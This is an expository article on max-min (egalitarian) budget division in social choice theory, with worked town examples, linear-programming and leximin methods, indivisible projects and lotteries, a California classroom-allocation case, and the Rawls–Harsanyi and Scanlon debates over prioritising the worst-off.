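# Max-min satisfaction as a rule for dividing a shared budget among groups with different preferences

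## What is a max-min division of a shared budget?

A max-min division of a shared budget makes the least-satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the study of how people with different preferences can reach one decision. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical case, in which a city council has a fixed sum to spend on local sports clubs and asks residents which clubs they like. The council needs a rule that turns their answers into an amount of money for each club. A rule that maximizes total satisfaction may leave the supporters of a small club with nothing. The max-min rule instead looks at how satisfied the worst-off group would be under each possible division and picks the division where that satisfaction is highest.

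Many economists and computer scientists call the max-min rule the "egalitarian rule", which Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) shorten to EGAL in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. Their model goes back to *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005). One prominent application is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Much of the research on participatory budgeting assumes that a project gets its full cost or nothing, as Suksompong and Teh note in their survey *Voting in Divisible Settings* (2026). In the model below, a project can receive any amount.

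### The budget model

Set the whole budget equal to 1, so that each project's funding is a fraction of it. There are *n* voters, and each voter *i* hands in a list $A_i$ of the projects she approves, with at least one project on it. A division *p* gives each project *x* a share $p(x)$, and the shares add up to 1. A voter's satisfaction is the share of the budget that goes to projects on her list:

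$$u_i(p) = \sum_{x \in A_i} p(x)$$

Someone who approves two projects that receive 20% and 30% of the money therefore has a satisfaction of 0.5.

A group here is everyone with the same list. Its members all have the same satisfaction, so the lowest satisfaction among groups is also the lowest among individuals, and the max-min division is the same whether one counts groups or people. Total satisfaction does depend on that choice, as the example below shows.

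The model makes three strong simplifying assumptions. Voters either approve of a project or don't (economists call such preferences dichotomous). Satisfaction rises in strict proportion to money, so a clinic that gets a quarter of the budget counts for a quarter of full satisfaction, even if that is too little for it to open. And the value of one project never depends on whether another exists. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) concede in *Fair mixing* that this last assumption is less natural for something like library funding, but they keep it because approvals are easy to collect. Other researchers have used rankings, numerical ratings, or ballots on which each voter writes down her ideal budget.

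### Three rules in one town

Take a town with 100 residents. Sixty want only a park, 30 want only a library and 10 want only a clinic. Three rules for dividing the town's budget differ only in the quantity they make as large as possible:

- **Utilitarian rule:** the sum of everyone's satisfaction, $\max_p \sum_i u_i(p)$.
- **Max-min rule:** the lowest satisfaction anyone has, $\max_p \min_i u_i(p)$.
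- **Nash product rule:** everyone's satisfactions multiplied together, $\max_p \prod_i u_i(p)$.

The utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to the park. Each 1% of the budget adds 0.01 to the satisfaction of every supporter of the project it funds, so it raises total satisfaction by 0.6 if spent on the park, 0.3 on the library and 0.1 on the clinic. With everything spent on the park, total satisfaction is 60, and 40 residents have a satisfaction of 0.

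*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) gives a larger example in which the same thing would happen. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than 10 million of them directed a total of over 300 million euros this way. If the government let each taxpayer list several organisations and then maximised the sum of satisfactions, all the money would go to the organisation with the most approvals, unless there was a tie.

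The max-min rule gives each of the town's three projects a third of the budget. The shares must add up to 1 and each group cares about only one project, so giving any project more than a third would leave another with less, lowering the minimum satisfaction. Everyone has a satisfaction of 1/3, for a total of 33.3. The clinic, with 10 supporters, gets as much as the park, with 60, because group size doesn't affect the calculation. Only this division reaches the highest minimum, but when several divisions do, leximin breaks the tie by raising the second-lowest satisfaction as far as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on.

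The Nash product has one factor per resident, so with shares *a*, *b* and *c* for the park, library and clinic it equals $a^{60} b^{30} c^{10}$. If any share is zero, the product is zero, which rules out the utilitarian division. For a small increase in a project's share, the product's proportional gain per unit of share is the project's number of supporters divided by its current share. At a third each, this rate is 180 for the park and 30 for the clinic, so moving money from the clinic to the park raises the product. The product is largest when the rates are equal, which happens at 60%, 30% and 10%, where all three are 100. Total satisfaction is then 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, and the lowest satisfaction of any resident is 0.10.

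Brandl and colleagues trace the idea of multiplying satisfactions to John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950. When every voter approves exactly one project, as in this town, the Nash product rule splits the money among the projects in proportion to their support.

### The individual fair share

A town might reasonably want to guarantee everyone a minimum level of satisfaction before it agrees to any rule. Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, starts from what he calls a modest principle, that "everyone is entitled to some benefit from the public decision". The standard way to quantify this is the individual fair share, which requires that each of the *n* voters have a satisfaction of at least 1/*n*. The rationale is that each voter holds an equal share of the power to decide and could use it for something she likes.

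The max-min rule always meets this condition. If each of the *n* voters picks one project she approves and adds 1/*n* of the budget to it, the whole budget is spent and each voter has a satisfaction of at least 1/*n*, because her own pick receives at least that much. The max-min division has the highest minimum satisfaction of all divisions, so its minimum is also at least 1/*n*.

In the town, the procedure in the proof produces the 60/30/10 split, whose minimum of 0.10 is far above the required 0.01. The individual fair share is a weak requirement, since a council that gave 98% to the park and 1% each to the library and the clinic would still meet it. The Nash product rule meets it too, but the utilitarian rule doesn't, because it gives 40 residents nothing.

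*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020) gives a floor for max-min that is usually much higher. If every voter approves at least one of some *k* projects, splitting the budget evenly among those projects gives everyone at least 1/*k*, so the max-min division must do at least as well. The town needs all three projects to reach everybody, so the floor is 1/3, which is exactly what max-min gives.

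The max-min division can give every voter more than the floor. If there are three projects and three voters, and each voter approves a different pair, then every voter approves at least one of any two projects, so the floor is 1/2. But splitting the budget equally among the three projects gives every voter 2/3.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the minimum satisfaction. Let *m* be the smallest number of projects that a max-min division can fund. If *m* is more than 1, the minimum satisfaction is at most 1 − 1/*m*. In a division that funds *m* projects, at least one project receives 1/*m* or more of the budget. Somebody must disapprove of that project, because otherwise the council could satisfy everyone completely by funding it alone, and *m* would be 1. That person misses out on at least 1/*m* of the budget. With the three voters and their pairs, *m* is 3 and the limit is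 2/3, so giving each project a third of the budget achieves the highest possible minimum satisfaction.

### Adding a school

Now suppose the town can also fund a school. The library group and the clinic group approve of it in addition to their first choices. The park group still wants only a park.

A division is efficient if no other division makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. In the original town, every way of spending the full budget was efficient, because taking money from any project hurt the people who wanted it. With the school on the list, spending money on the library is wasteful, because the same money spent on the school would satisfy the 30 library supporters and the 10 clinic supporters as well. Spending money on the clinic is wasteful for the same reason. An efficient division therefore splits the budget between the park and the school and gives the other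 two projects nothing.

Max-min splits the budget evenly. It now takes two projects to reach everybody, so the floor and the ceiling are both 1/2. The Nash product rule gives 60% to the park and 40% to the school, in proportion to their 60 and 40 supporters. The utilitarian rule still gives everything to the park because it has more supporters.

| Town | Rule | Division | Total satisfaction | Lowest satisfaction |
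|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the school | Utilitarian | park 100% | 60 | 0 |
| | Nash product | park 60%, library 30%, clinic 10% | 46 | 0.10 |
| | Max-min | one third each | 33.3 | 0.33 |
| With the school | Utilitarian | park 100% | 60 | 0 |
| | Nash product | park 60%, school 40% | 52 | 0.40 |
| | Max-min | park 50%, school 50% | 50 | 0.50 |

These totals add up satisfaction over people, and adding it up over groups gives different answers. In the town without the school, every division has a group total of 1, so a utilitarian who counted groups would have no basis for choosing. When the school is an option, that utilitarian would give the school the whole budget, because it satisfies two groups and the park satisfies one.

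Adding the school also means that equal satisfaction no longer coincides with equal money. An equal split would give each of the four projects 25% of the budget. The park group would then have a satisfaction of 0.25, and the other two groups would have 0.5 each because they each approve two projects. Max-min gives two of the projects no money, and every group has a satisfaction of 0.5.

Max-min also does not always make people equally satisfied. If a new resident who approved both the park and the school moved in, her satisfaction would be 1 while everyone else stayed at 0.5. The division would not change, because no other division would give all of them more than 0.5.

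Inefficiency can be harder to spot than in the school example. Moulin uses a problem with five voters and five projects, *a* to *e*:

- Voter 1 approves only *d*.
- Voter 2 approves *c*, *d* and *e*.
- Voter 3 approves *a* and *b*.
- Voter 4 approves *a* and *c*.
- Voter 5 approves *b*, *d* and *e*.

A division that funds both *b* and *c* is wasteful, although neither looks like a bad project on its own, since no other single project pleases all of its supporters and someone else. Moving 1% of the budget from *b* to *a* and another 1% from *c* to *d* makes voter 1 better off and nobody worse off, because voters 2 to 5 each lose 1% on one project and gain it back on another. Max-min avoids this waste by giving half the budget to *a* and half to *d*, which gives all five voters a satisfaction of 0.5. The utilitarian rule gives everything to *d*, which voters 1, 2 and 5 approve.

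### Private shares, time and lotteries

The school raised the max-min level from 1/3 to 1/2 without any increase in the budget, but only because a school is a public project, so the same money can satisfy two groups at once. If the council instead gave each group its own cash, each group would benefit only from its own share, and the best equal split would remain a third each. Suksompong and Teh make the same distinction between fair division, which deals with what each person receives privately, and voting, which deals with an outcome that everybody shares.

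The similar-sounding "maximin share" applies to private goods, when people divide objects that they can't cut up, the kind of problem that Babaioff, Ezra and Feige study. A person's maximin share is the most value she could guarantee herself if she sorted all the objects into as many bundles as there are people and received the bundle she likes least. With two people and three objects that she values at 3, 2 and 1, her best sorting puts the first object in one bundle and the other two in the second, so her maximin share is 3. The maximin share is a benchmark for judging what one person receives, while the max-min rule picks an outcome for everyone.

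The budget doesn't have to be money. In the 2003 working paper that preceded their article, Bogomolnaia and colleagues wrote about lotteries and shares of time. For example, a club can ask its members which weekly meeting slots they can attend, and a member's satisfaction is then the fraction of meetings she can attend. In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) suggest a seminar that uses a poll to decide to hold 10% of its meetings on Wednesdays, 50% on Thursdays and 40% on Fridays.

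In a lottery, a project's share is its chance of winning the whole budget, and a voter's satisfaction is the chance that a project they approve wins. The arithmetic is the same as for dividing the budget, but the outcome for residents is different. If the town without the school ran its max-min division as a lottery, each group would have a one-in-three chance of getting everything it wanted, and after the draw two of the three groups would have nothing. Aziz and colleagues point out that people who use lotteries to pick a winner usually want to leave as little as possible to chance, and that this aim tends to conflict with spreading a budget so that everyone gets something.

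## How is the max-min division found, and how are ties settled?

The town with the school has only four projects, so a short argument was enough to find its max-min division. With many projects and thousands of ballots, a computer can find it by solving a linear program, which is a problem where the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the project shares $p(x)$ and one extra number, *t*, which stands for the lowest satisfaction:

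$$\max\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in A_g} p(x) \ge t \;\text{ for every group } g, \qquad \sum_x p(x) = 1, \qquad p(x) \ge 0$$

Since *t* can't exceed any group's satisfaction, making *t* as large as possible makes the lowest satisfaction as large as possible.

In the town, *p*, *l*, *c* and *s* are the shares of the budget spent on the park, library, clinic and school. The three groups' constraints are $p \ge t$, $l + s \ge t$ and $c + s \ge t$. Adding the first two gives $p + l + s \ge 2t$. These three shares total at most 1, so *t* is at most 1/2. Spending half on the park and half on the school reaches that level.

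### Proving that no division does better

Adding two constraints together is a special case of a more general method, which gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the groups' satisfactions. The lowest satisfaction can never be higher than this average. Money spent on a project raises the average in proportion to the combined weight of the groups that approve the project, so the average is highest when the whole budget goes to the project with the largest combined weight. That weight is therefore an upper limit on the satisfaction that any division can guarantee to every group.

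Put a weight of 1/2 on the park group and 1/4 on each of the other two. The park then has a combined weight of 1/2, and so does the school, while the library and the clinic have 1/4 each. No project exceeds 1/2, so nobody can guarantee every group more than 0.5. Other weights also give valid ceilings, but higher ones:

| Weights (park, library, clinic groups) | Park | Library | Clinic | School | Ceiling |
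|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| By population: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each ceiling is the best result a utilitarian could get with those group weights. Finding the weights that give the lowest ceiling is a second linear program, called the dual of the first. By a standard theorem, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the max-min level equals the lowest ceiling.

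The weights give the highest achievable minimum satisfaction, but they don't always determine the division. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, spending everything on the park also produces a weighted average of 0.5, but it leaves two groups with nothing. The weights still show which groups limit the minimum, since a group with a positive weight in the dual's solution has exactly the minimum satisfaction in every max-min division. The new resident who approves both the park and the school would get a weight of zero, because any weight on her would count towards both projects and raise the ceiling.

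### Divisions that tie on the minimum

Suppose group 1 approves projects *a* and *a2*, group 2 approves *b*, and group 3 approves *a* and *b*. Groups 1 and 2 have no project in common, so the highest possible minimum satisfaction is 0.5. Spending half the budget on *a2* and half on *b* gives all three groups 0.5. Spending the first half on *a* instead would raise group 3 to 1 without lowering the others. Both divisions solve the linear program, as does any split of that first half between *a* and *a2*, so a computer could return any of them.

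Leximin picks the division that funds *a*. To compare two divisions, list the satisfactions in each from lowest to highest and find the first place where the lists differ. The division with the higher number there is better, so (0.5, 0.5, 1) beats (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The usual way to compute leximin, which Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah describe in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, is to solve a series of linear programs:

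1. Find the highest possible minimum.
2. Identify the groups that cannot have more than this in any division that achieves it, and fix their satisfaction at that level.
3. Make the lowest satisfaction among the remaining groups as high as possible, while keeping the fixed groups where they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group has a fixed level.

Each round fixes at least one group. If every remaining group could rise above the minimum in some optimal division, averaging those divisions would raise all of them above it at once, so the minimum would not have been as high as possible.

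Step 2 uses the dual weights to determine which groups to fix. In the division that funds *a2* and *b*, all three groups have 0.5, and fixing all of them there would preserve the waste. The only weights that lower the ceiling to 0.5 are 1/2 on group 1, 1/2 on group 2 and 0 on group 3, so the first round fixes only groups 1 and 2. The second round then raises group 3 to 1.

Aziz and colleagues note in *Fair mixing* that each group's satisfaction is the same in every leximin division, and that the outcome is always efficient. If one division gave two groups satisfactions of 0.4 and 0.6, and another gave them 0.6 and 0.4, a division halfway between would give both groups 0.5, so neither of the original two could be the best. Leximin divisions can still differ in how much money each project gets. If exactly the same groups approve two projects, moving funds from one to the other changes nobody's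 satisfaction.

### Projects that need their full cost

The averaging arguments fail when a project must receive its full cost or nothing. If three groups each want a different project, and each project costs 60 out of a budget of 100, the council can fund only one, leaving two groups with a satisfaction of zero. The minimum satisfaction is also zero if the council funds nothing, so the minimum alone ranks all four choices equally.

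Leximin ranks funding one project above funding none, because (0, 0, 0.6) ranks above (0, 0, 0). If each group counts once, the three projects tie. If each person counts once, and the groups have 60, 30 and 10 members, leximin funds the largest group's project because that leaves the fewest people at zero. Whether we counted groups or people made no difference when the budget was freely divisible.

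Leximin can also conflict with spending the whole budget. Sreedurga and colleagues (2022), in *Maxmin Participatory Budgeting*, give an example in which three villages share $50 million for building schools:

- Village X proposes schools costing $10 million, $20 million, $20 million and $60 million.
- Village Y proposes schools costing $14 million, $14 million and $16 million.
- Village Z proposes one school costing $6 million.

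Z can't receive more than $6 million, so any affordable plan that builds Z's school and at least one school in each other village has the highest possible minimum. The paper's plan spends the whole budget, with $30 million for X and $14 million for Y. Leximin would choose a $20 million school for X and the $16 million school for Y, because this raises the second-lowest amount from $14 million to $16 million. The remaining $8 million wouldn't cover another school.

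Sreedurga and colleagues also show that max-min can reject a project that everyone approves. With a budget of 6, suppose two voters approve a shared project costing 1, and each also approves a different project costing 3. Funding the two expensive projects gives each voter 3 units of approved spending. Funding the shared project leaves enough for only one of the expensive projects, so one voter would get just 1. If the budget were freely divisible, the shared project would receive all of it and satisfy both voters completely.

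A lottery can give every group a chance even when no single choice can satisfy them all. With the three projects costing 60, the leximin lottery gives each group a one-in-three chance. The dual argument again shows that no lottery can guarantee every group a better chance, because with a weight of 1/3 on each group, every affordable choice satisfies groups with a combined weight of at most 1/3.

The chances improve if the council can overspend occasionally. *Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a division that funds fractions of projects and turns each fraction into a probability of funding the whole project. The method picks two projects with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, then randomly raises one probability and lowers the other, keeping expected spending constant, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. It repeats this until at most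 one project is undecided, and a final draw settles that one. These steps leave each project's overall chance unchanged, and the final spending differs from the budget by at most the cost of one project.

In the example, an equal division of 100 pays for 5/9 of each project. The method funds two projects, for 120, with probability 2/3 and one project, for 60, with probability 1/3. Spending averages 100 and each group has a 5/9 chance of getting its project, but the council goes over budget two times out of three.

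### How hard the calculation is

Requiring whole projects changes the program only by restricting each project's variable to 0 or 1, but it makes the problem much harder. Sreedurga and colleagues prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, even if all the costs are small numbers. For example, if every project costs 1 and the budget is *k*, checking whether everyone can have at least one approved project means checking whether some *k* projects cover all the voters, which is a well-known hard problem called set cover.

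Real elections can be easier because many voters submit the same list. In a 2018 vote in Powązki, in Warsaw, 3,482 voters submitted only 16 different lists. But even with one voter who approves everything, finding the set of projects that comes closest to using up the budget can be hard when the costs are large and irregular. Sreedurga and colleagues give an exact polynomial-time method for elections with few distinct lists and costs that become small numbers when divided by a common factor. For example, if every cost is a multiple of $100 million, a budget of $10 billion becomes a budget of 100.

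They also propose a shortcut for the general case. It solves the version of the problem that allows partial funding, ranks the projects by how much money they receive there, and funds them in full in that order until the next one doesn't fit. If the budget always covers more projects than the longest ballot lists, the shortcut's minimum is at least

$$\text{OPT} - h\,(b - \text{OPT})$$

where OPT is the best possible minimum, *b* is the budget and *h* is the number of projects on the longest ballot. This is a weak guarantee, because it is zero or negative whenever OPT is half the budget or less. In practice the shortcut did much better and found an exact optimum in every election the researchers tested from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data. In any election where the best possible minimum is zero, however, every selection of projects is optimal, so matching the optimum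 there is no achievement. They also prove that no strategyproof algorithm that keeps funding projects until nothing else fits can guarantee more than 2/3 of the best minimum.

Lotteries make the calculation easier. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find a leximin lottery by repeatedly solving utilitarian problems. As in the dual program, the method puts weights on the voters, looks for the affordable selection with the highest weighted total, and uses the result to adjust the weights. When each project must be funded fully or not at all, each search is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of projects within a cost limit. Known algorithms can get as close as one likes to the best value in polynomial time. The paper proves that the lottery is as accurate as the utilitarian solutions used to build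 it, so a city can also get as close as it likes to the leximin lottery.

### Spare classrooms in California

Kurokawa and colleagues designed a leximin lottery for a large California school district, which they don't name. State law requires districts to share public school facilities fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The district was dividing its unused classrooms by hand, and in May 2014 a representative asked the researchers for a provably fair method.

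In this design, each charter school says how many classrooms it needs and which buildings it would accept. It gets all of its classrooms in one acceptable building or none, because schools had always turned down offers that split them across sites. A school's satisfaction is its probability of getting what it asked for. The procedure is the same as for the town's parks and libraries, although classrooms are private goods rather than public ones.

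One of their examples shows that leximin does more than remove waste. Building A has one free classroom and building B has two:

- School 1 needs one room and accepts only A.
- School 2 needs one room and accepts either building.
- School 3 needs one room and accepts only B.
- School 4 needs two rooms and accepts only B.

Schools 3 and 4 can't both be in B, so the highest possible minimum probability is 1/2. One efficient lottery gives school 2 a room for certain and every other school a probability of 1/2. Leximin instead gives schools 1 and 2 a probability of 3/4 each and leaves schools 3 and 4 at 1/2, because this raises the third-lowest probability from 1/2 to 3/4.

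The researchers prove that each of *n* charter schools has at least a 1/*n* chance of getting its rooms, and that no school would prefer another's allocation to its own. The lottery is also efficient, and no group of schools can misreport so that every member benefits.

The lottery fills, on average, at least a quarter of the largest number of classrooms that any allocation could fill. The researchers conjecture that the true figure is one half, and they show that it can't be higher. No similar guarantee holds for the number of schools served. Suppose a building has 10 free rooms, 10 schools need one room each, and 100 schools need all 10. Leximin serves barely more than one school on average, although the building could house all 10 small schools together.

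In simulations based on the district's data, leximin avoided such extremes. On average, it served at least 98% of the largest possible number of schools and filled at least 98% of the largest possible number of classrooms. Finding the exact leximin lottery is NP-hard in this setting too, and a direct version of the algorithm couldn't handle more than 15 schools. A version that uses the dual program handled 300 schools, more than any US district has, in just over three minutes.

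In January 2015 the district asked its charter schools to list acceptable buildings, to compare the algorithm's results with its own allocations. It ended the collaboration that April without telling the researchers why. They report that it had been hard to win support for randomization. They also report that calling the method a "lottery" made it easier to understand but prompted legal objections, even though many charter schools admit students by lottery.

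## Why put the least-satisfied group first?

In the town without the school, the max-min rule achieves little more than half of the highest possible total satisfaction. Defenders of the rule have three main arguments that the loss is worth it. They can claim that people would choose max-min if they didn't know which group they would be in, that its division is the easiest to justify to each person separately, or that the rule follows from a few simple conditions on how to compare divisions.

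### Choosing without knowing your group

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines people agreeing on the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human beings and economies, but not their own class, talents or religion. Rawls calls this the original position. He holds that the rules people would choose there are fair, because nobody could tailor them to their own advantage.

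Rawls argues that people in the original position should be cautious. They should judge each option by its worst possible outcome and pick the option whose worst outcome is best, which decision theorists call the maximin rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thinks this is rational under three conditions:

- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
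- Maximin guarantees her a level she can live with, so she cares relatively little about getting more.
- The other options could leave her with something she could not accept.

Rawls thinks all three conditions hold when people in the original position compare his principles with utilitarianism. A utilitarian society might restrict a minority's religious freedom if the majority gained enough, and someone who ended up in that minority could not go back and choose different principles.

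The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment since 1953, but he drew a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, assumes that the chooser has the same probability, 1/*n*, of turning out to be each of the society's *n* members. If she maximises her expected utility, she maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n$$

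which is the average utility of the whole society. In the town, take a resident's satisfaction as her utility. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 residents can expect 0.60 if the park gets everything, 0.46 under the Nash product rule and 0.33 under max-min. She chooses the park, although she has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

Harsanyi also thinks maximin is a bad decision rule in general. Suppose a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take the second. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so maximin favours the dull job however safe the flight is. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi argues that people who follow maximin act as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain.

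Rawls agreed that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He gave a counterexample in which one option pays either 0 or 100, and another pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin favours the second option, which is absurd in most situations. But it makes sense if the chooser will die without 0.01, and defenders of Rawls think the stakes in the original position are similarly high. They compare the choice to buying insurance. Even someone who loves gambling has a reason to avoid the risk here, because she might otherwise end up in a repressive society that doesn't let her gamble.

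Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about whether the chooser should use probabilities. Rawls thought she shouldn't without evidence for them, but Harsanyi replied that she can't avoid it. If someone must choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if he loses, her choice shows whether she thinks his chances are at least even. Harsanyi added that equal probabilities can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the whole disagreement is moral rather than technical, since Rawls's setup expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity while Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality. That seems right insofar as no theorem about rational choice can settle how much a person should know behind the veil.

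### Is max-min just extreme caution?

Harsanyi's chooser may be risk-averse. If each gain in satisfaction adds less to her utility than the last, she will want to spread the money. With a logarithmic utility function, for example, she would choose the Nash product division of 60%, 30% and 10%. The more she dislikes risk, the closer her choice comes to a third for each project. She reaches an equal split only in the limit, where no improvement in her other possible outcomes could make up for the slightest worsening of the worst one. So from behind Harsanyi's veil, max-min does amount to extreme risk aversion.

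But someone can favour the worst-off group without being afraid of risk. The economist Peter Hammond pointed out in a 1982 essay that maximising the lowest utility in society, which reflects an extreme concern with equality between people, differs from maximising welfare in the worst possible state of the world. Suppose next year is equally likely to be dry or wet. Plan A gives every group a satisfaction of 0.9 in a dry year and 0.2 in a wet one, while plan B gives every group 0.3 in both. A council that cares about the expected satisfaction of the worst-off group chooses plan A, because 0.55 is more than 0.3. An extremely cautious council chooses plan B, because its worst outcome is 0.3 rather than 0.2.

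The linear program from the previous section gives another way to look at Harsanyi's diagnosis. Rawls wrote that a person following maximin chooses as if an enemy were going to assign her place in society. In the town with the school, suppose the enemy has to set the odds of her being in each group before the council divides the money. His best odds are the weights that gave the lowest ceiling, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because no division then gives her an expected satisfaction above 0.5. The max-min division gives her 0.5 whatever the odds, because every group gets exactly that. A person who refuses to rely on any odds can therefore favour it as the best guarantee available, without believing that she is bound to be in any particular group.

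However, a real council knows the odds, because the ballots show that 60 of the 100 residents are in the park group. Keeping residents ignorant of the odds would mean hiding the sizes of the groups as well as each person's membership, and it isn't obvious why fairness requires that.

### What carries over from Rawls to a town budget

Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, meaning the people in the lowest income class, as much as possible. It concerns primary goods, which are things people need for almost any plan of life, and in particular income, wealth and positions of power. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for a town's spending on parks and clinics, and it comes after equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The principle gives no priority to a few rich residents who want only an opera house,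 even though they may well be the group least satisfied with the town's budget.

Rawls did not base the difference principle on maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls that rule and the equity criterion "two very different things". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he later accepted that the decision rule alone cannot justify the principle, because a society could guarantee basic liberties and a decent minimum income, and then maximise average utility. Nobody in that society would risk an intolerable outcome, and the third condition for using maximin is that the alternatives carry such a risk.

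The argument from caution usually fails for a town budget, because a resident whose clinic gets no money keeps her vote, her income and her freedom of religion, and she can ask for funding again next year. The argument is stronger if the budget pays for something vital, such as a village's only source of clean water.

Rawls's main argument for the difference principle is about reciprocity, and it applies better to budgets. Shares start out equal, and some people may have more only if the people with least also gain as much as they can. Under this rule, the better-off never prosper at the expense of the worst-off. Max-min allows similar inequalities in a budget. The new resident who approves both the park and the school is more satisfied than everyone else, but nobody has less because of her.

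Rawls has a second argument, which he calls the strains of commitment, that also applies in a weaker form. People who agree to a principle must be able to live with it willingly, and Rawls thinks that is too much to ask of those who must sacrifice their prospects so that luckier people can have even more. A group that gets nothing from the town's budget year after year has less at stake, but it also has little reason to support the arrangement. This counts against the utilitarian division, but it doesn't show that the clinic group needs a third of the money rather than a tenth.

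### Comparing complaints one by one

In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1982) objects that Rawls and Harsanyi both turn a question about many people into a choice by one self-interested person who doesn't know who she is. Scanlon would rather ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, assuming that everybody wants principles that all can accept. Even if an equal chance of being anyone might make it rational to bet on the principle with the highest average utility, the people who lose under that principle could still have a reasonable complaint. Their position may be terrible, and the average may be high only because many other people are slightly better off.

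This approach compares each person's complaint with those of other individuals, one at a time, without adding them up. Scanlon notes that his discussion has much in common with Thomas Nagel's essay *Equality*. The essay contrasts majority principles, which let a majority outvote or outweigh a minority, with unanimity principles, which require a justification to each person.

In a different town of 100 residents, 91 want only a park, and the other nine each want a different project that nobody else approves. The council plans to spend the whole budget on the park, but one of the nine asks for 5% of it for a footpath. This would lower each park supporter's satisfaction from 1 to 0.95 and raise hers from 0 to 0.05. Her complaint is stronger than any individual park supporter's because she would gain as much as each of them would lose, and she is much worse off. A utilitarian would refuse her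 request because the park supporters' losses add up to 4.55, which is more than her gain of 0.05.

This is an attractive defense of the footpath, but it doesn't fully justify max-min. Suppose the council gives the park 55% and each of the other nine projects 5%, and someone then proposes the max-min division, which gives all ten 10% each.

| Division | Each of 91 park supporters | Each of the other nine | Total satisfaction |
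|---|---|---|---|
| Park only | 1.00 | 0 | 91 |
| Park 55%, others 5% each | 0.55 | 0.05 | 50.5 |
| Max-min: 10% each | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |

Moving from the second division to the third lowers every park supporter's satisfaction by 0.45 and raises that of each of the nine by 0.05. Even without adding up the gains and losses, it is hard to see why a park supporter should accept this, because her loss is nine times as large as anyone's gain and leaves her with no more than the others have.

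Harsanyi makes this kind of objection with medical examples. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. With the drug, the first, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle favours the cancer patient because he is worse off. In another, an extremely expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would mean denying higher education to many gifted students. Harsanyi says the principle would require the treatment no matter how many students lost their education.

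Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it doesn't apply to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi thought this a poor defence because the examples are easy to scale up. A health service, for instance, has to decide whether to prioritise the hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit most or those who are most seriously ill. He also asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply. A defender of Rawls can reply that the relevant difference is between basic institutions and particular decisions, not between large and small numbers. But that reply doesn't support using max-min for a town budget, which is a particular decision.

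Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about Kant's principle that people should treat each other as ends and never merely as means. Rawls thought that denying someone resources because others would benefit more from them treats her merely as a means. Harsanyi found this far-fetched, because nobody is using her body, her abilities or her property. He argued that if it were true, it would count even more against the difference principle, because that principle sacrifices one person's urgent needs to another's trivial ones.

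Scanlon doesn't claim that the worst-off person's complaint always prevails. Her complaint is stronger the worse her position is in absolute terms, and the more she could gain relative to what somebody else would have to give up. These considerations probably favour the second division in the table over the third, although Scanlon gives no formula for weighing them. He also leaves open how the number of people affected should count.

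Whether the argument supports max-min depends on how we measure a complaint. One way is to measure how far a person falls short of full satisfaction. In the budget model, a person's satisfaction $u_i$ would be 1 if the whole budget went to a project she approves, so her complaint is $1 - u_i$. The least-satisfied person then has the largest complaint, so minimizing the largest complaint is the same as max-min.

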